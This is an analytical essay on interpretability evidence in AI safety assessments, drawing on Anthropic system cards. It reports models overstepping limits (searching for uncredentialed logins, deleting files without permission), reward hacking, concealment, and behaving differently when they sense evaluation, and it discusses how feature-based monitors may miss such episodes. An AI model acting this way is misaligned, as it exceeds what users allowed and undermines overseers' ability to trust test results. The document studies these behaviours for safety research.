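To support a storage claim, a researcher would therefore have to study those weights directly. They could calculate from the unedited weights what the MLP adds when it receives the tower feature, and check that this favours Paris. They could then remove that part of the MLP's response and test, with both open questions and sentence completions, whether the model can no longer name the tower's city but can still give its height. If the model still named Paris, the MLP could hold one of several copies of the link between the tower and Paris.

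## How activation evidence is used in AI safety assessments

AI developers now cite features as evidence of what a model represents about its own situation and conduct. A feature might be evidence that the model represents a conversation as a test, or its own code as unsafe. This content comes from the prompt and the model's own output, so nobody has to show that particular weights store it, but the response, effect and carrying claims still matter.

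A detailed example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model because of its cybersecurity skills.

### Monitoring features during training

Anthropic used SAE features to look for worrying behaviour during *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The procedure had five steps:

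1. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs of texts for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). The researchers used these pairs to find matching SAE features.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's maximum activity on each transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
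4. They used a Claude model to group the flagged transcripts, and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. They filtered the remaining groups for concerning behaviour and read the worst cases themselves.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for files about how its task would be scored. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the features' activity as a training signal.

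The procedure needs only a response claim. The fourth step is essential because a feature for deception can be active on a novel about a liar. If someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the model itself did anything wrong, the transcript is the evidence of wrongdoing, and the feature's activation is only a reason to review it.

The number of flags doesn't measure how common a behaviour is, because each feature automatically flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set. Fifty independent features would together flag about 40% of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Flags also don't show how many bad episodes the features miss. The share of transcripts still flagged after removing irrelevant cases is more informative. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that one class of evaluation-awareness features was active for relevant reasons on about 1 in 1,000 transcripts.

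### When amplifying a feature suppresses the behaviour

In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked at one of the riskiest suggestions. If the feature helps to drive the search, as its activation suggests, amplifying it should make the model search more and inhibiting it should make the model search less.

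Anthropic tested this by steering with the feature while the model continued the transcript. Inhibiting the feature reduced the search, because the model no longer considered the risky step and worked on the task by ordinary means. But amplifying the feature also strongly reduced the search. The model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue, even at steering strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

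A feature can have this effect if it makes the model more likely both to consider an act and to refuse it. These numbers are invented:

| Steering | Chance of considering the act | Chance of refusing after considering it | Chance of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Positive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification made it rarer. This would happen if moderate amplification mainly raised the chance that the model considered the act, and stronger amplification also raised the chance that it refused.

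The label implied the wrong sign for the effect of amplifying the feature because it names a concept. Writing unsafe code and warning someone about it both involve that concept, just as *Kill humans* and *Don't kill humans* share a concept in Chalmers's example. Both kinds of passage could activate the feature and would fit its label equally well. A probe fitted to the model's ordinary behaviour would probably also give the wrong sign, since the feature was active during the risky search.

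The evidence supports the claims that the feature responds to particular inputs and that amplifying it changes the model's behavior. It doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the original search, which ablation would have tested more directly. The published curve also comes from a single transcript, and Anthropic reports no control for it that amplified a random direction or a different feature. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the explicit refusals, but amplifying another feature with unpleasant associations might also have produced them.

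Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, and that this connotation triggers refusal when the feature is highly active. It notes that the ten *emotion vectors* most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated emotions such as disgust and rage. Anthropic derives these vectors by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. But the closest vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so its direction accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Researchers could test the explanation by removing the emotional component and steering again, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "starts with S" component.

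Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, with no clear relation between a feature's effect and how its activity had shifted. The sign of a feature's effect measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

In another experiment on an early version of the model, activity and effect were consistent. Anthropic took real coding transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each transcript off just before that action and let the model continue under steering. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards "frustration", "paranoia" or traits such as "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

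Anthropic then compared transcripts without steering. The positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar transcripts, and the negative emotion vectors were less active. This is better evidence for a carrying claim than steering alone, because the differences that occur without steering are in the direction expected from the steering results. But these differences may be too small to matter, and the vectors may not represent emotions.

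*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises the possibility that an emotion vector picks up part of a model's representation of its situation, such as how few options it has left or whether anyone is monitoring it. This could happen because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris notes that "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful, as we would expect if both shifted it towards representing a risky situation.

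The card also describes two episodes in which the model concealed something it had done. Anthropic analysed these with SAE features and text readings but reports no emotion vector measurements for them, which Peiris proposes adding. If the emotion vectors' activations didn't change while features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss such episodes. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't settle what the vectors represent during destructive actions. Peiris's alternative is also hard to refute, since almost any behaviour could count as the pattern that suits some situation.

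### Steering against evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only because it treats a scenario as a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic describes this *evaluation awareness* as verbalized if the model's text mentions a test, and unverbalized if only its activations suggest one. The company inhibits activation directions that seem to represent evaluation awareness to find out whether it affects behaviour.

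For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic tested 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were *contrastive vectors*, each the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as one describing an AI that is undergoing testing and one describing an AI that is talking to a user. The scenarios gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files:

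| Test | Responses that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most directions led to misaligned actions in 1–5% of the 100 scenarios or in none. As a control, Anthropic inhibited ten random SAE features with the same length as the chosen ones, and none led to a misaligned action. If each was tested on all 100 prompts, that is 1,000 responses without a misaligned action, so chance doesn't explain a rate of 8%. The control is less suitable for the contrastive vectors because their lengths varied. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering.

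Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting it would weaken both. It considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the passages that most activate the features mention good or bad conduct. A later result weakens this argument, because amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" produced refusals, although nothing in the label suggested it would.

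To see whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic sampled ten responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. The prediction was weaker still when Anthropic used only activity on the prompt, which can't reflect what the model wrote in its response. Anthropic says the features explain only a small part of the variation. The results support an effect claim for some directions and scenarios, and weakly support a carrying claim.

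For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four contrastive vectors and a more closely matched control, which consisted of vectors from neutral pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic set the steering strength to 0.1 times the average length of the activations, about the highest strength that didn't make the model's output abnormal. Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. Inhibiting it caused a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The resulting rate was higher than for the unsteered Opus 4.5 but lower than for Sonnet 4.5.

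This may mean that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very difficult to test. A third possibility is that the model becomes more obliging because inhibiting "testing" along this vector also steers it towards "having a conversation with a user". Sentences about trains can't rule this out, but a vector contrasting conversation with an activity other than testing could.

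Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero however Anthropic steered the model. For blackmail, text readings of the activations still found evaluation awareness at fairly high rates after steering, so the result doesn't show that this awareness had no effect on the model's behavior.

For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived vectors for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. As before, inhibiting them increased cooperation with misuse. The explanation based on conversation is less plausible here because these vectors came from many matched prompts. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

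### Text readings and how researchers check them

The readings come from an *activation verbalizer*, a language model trained to take a single activation and describe its content in words. (The Opus 4.6 card calls it an activation oracle.) Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains it. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text z, and a second language model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training both together minimises

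L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], with z = V(h)

This is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of feature activations. The trained versions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. But the objective doesn't reward true statements, and the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readings often contained false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

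They also checked some readings by causal edits. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the reading already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers tested this in three steps:

- They edited the reading by hand, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
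- They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z).
- They added this direction to the activation at that one token, h′ = h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, so this is evidence for an effect claim.

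Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text is closer to an interchange intervention. This replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan. The claim that the activation carries the plan therefore has better support in Haiku. In Opus, the plan may be spread over several tokens, matter more at another layer, or be partly missing from the reconstruction.

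The rhyme edit also contains the words it is supposed to produce, so it might just make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and steered with the difference, which made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number. This is good evidence that the edited direction affects how the model treats the reward, although the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. A further control would be to edit the reading so that odd numbers carry the penalty, which should keep the answers even.

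Editing a reading can't show whether a model "really" thinks it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely. Readings mentioned evaluation more often on tests than in ordinary use. Mentions increased when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, decreased when they steered it away, and did not increase when they made the prompts more realistic. They counted a transcript as aware if the reading for any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These checks support a response claim, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

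In audits, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was about 0.3% (7 of about 2,700 turns). A probe built from contrastive prompts agreed only weakly with these readings, so at least one of the two methods is unreliable on individual turns.

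The readings also suggested that the model sometimes considered how a grader would judge its work without writing this down. Anthropic states that it didn't test whether this affected the output, so the evidence supports only a response claim. In one of these cases, Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness, and suggests that the SAE may have been too small to learn one. Elsewhere, the card treats a lack of activity as evidence. When the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up, no concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes to suggest that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active soon afterwards, which strengthens this inference by showing that the SAE had learned them. But the model could still have had an intention that the SAE represents in some other way.

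### System cards since June 2026

Later system cards also use this kind of evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. Activity in a feature for rule-breaking could show that the model registers what kind of action it is taking, but would not by itself show that the model judges the action to be wrong. Anthropic had made this distinction when it assessed Mythos Preview's search for credentials. It found signs that the model represented the search as risky, but no clear evidence that the model represented it as wrong.

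In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. (The publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) In the card's main measure of evaluation awareness, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from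 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a percentage of turns. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 55% of ten-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn. The new score also requires the awareness to be linked to a choice.

That requirement makes the score sound like a carrying claim, since it implies that the awareness shaped what the model did. But a judge who sees a reading about tests next to a cautious decision can't tell whether the model would have decided differently without the awareness. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 would provide such an estimate if the researchers also checked that the steering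 had removed the unverbalized awareness.
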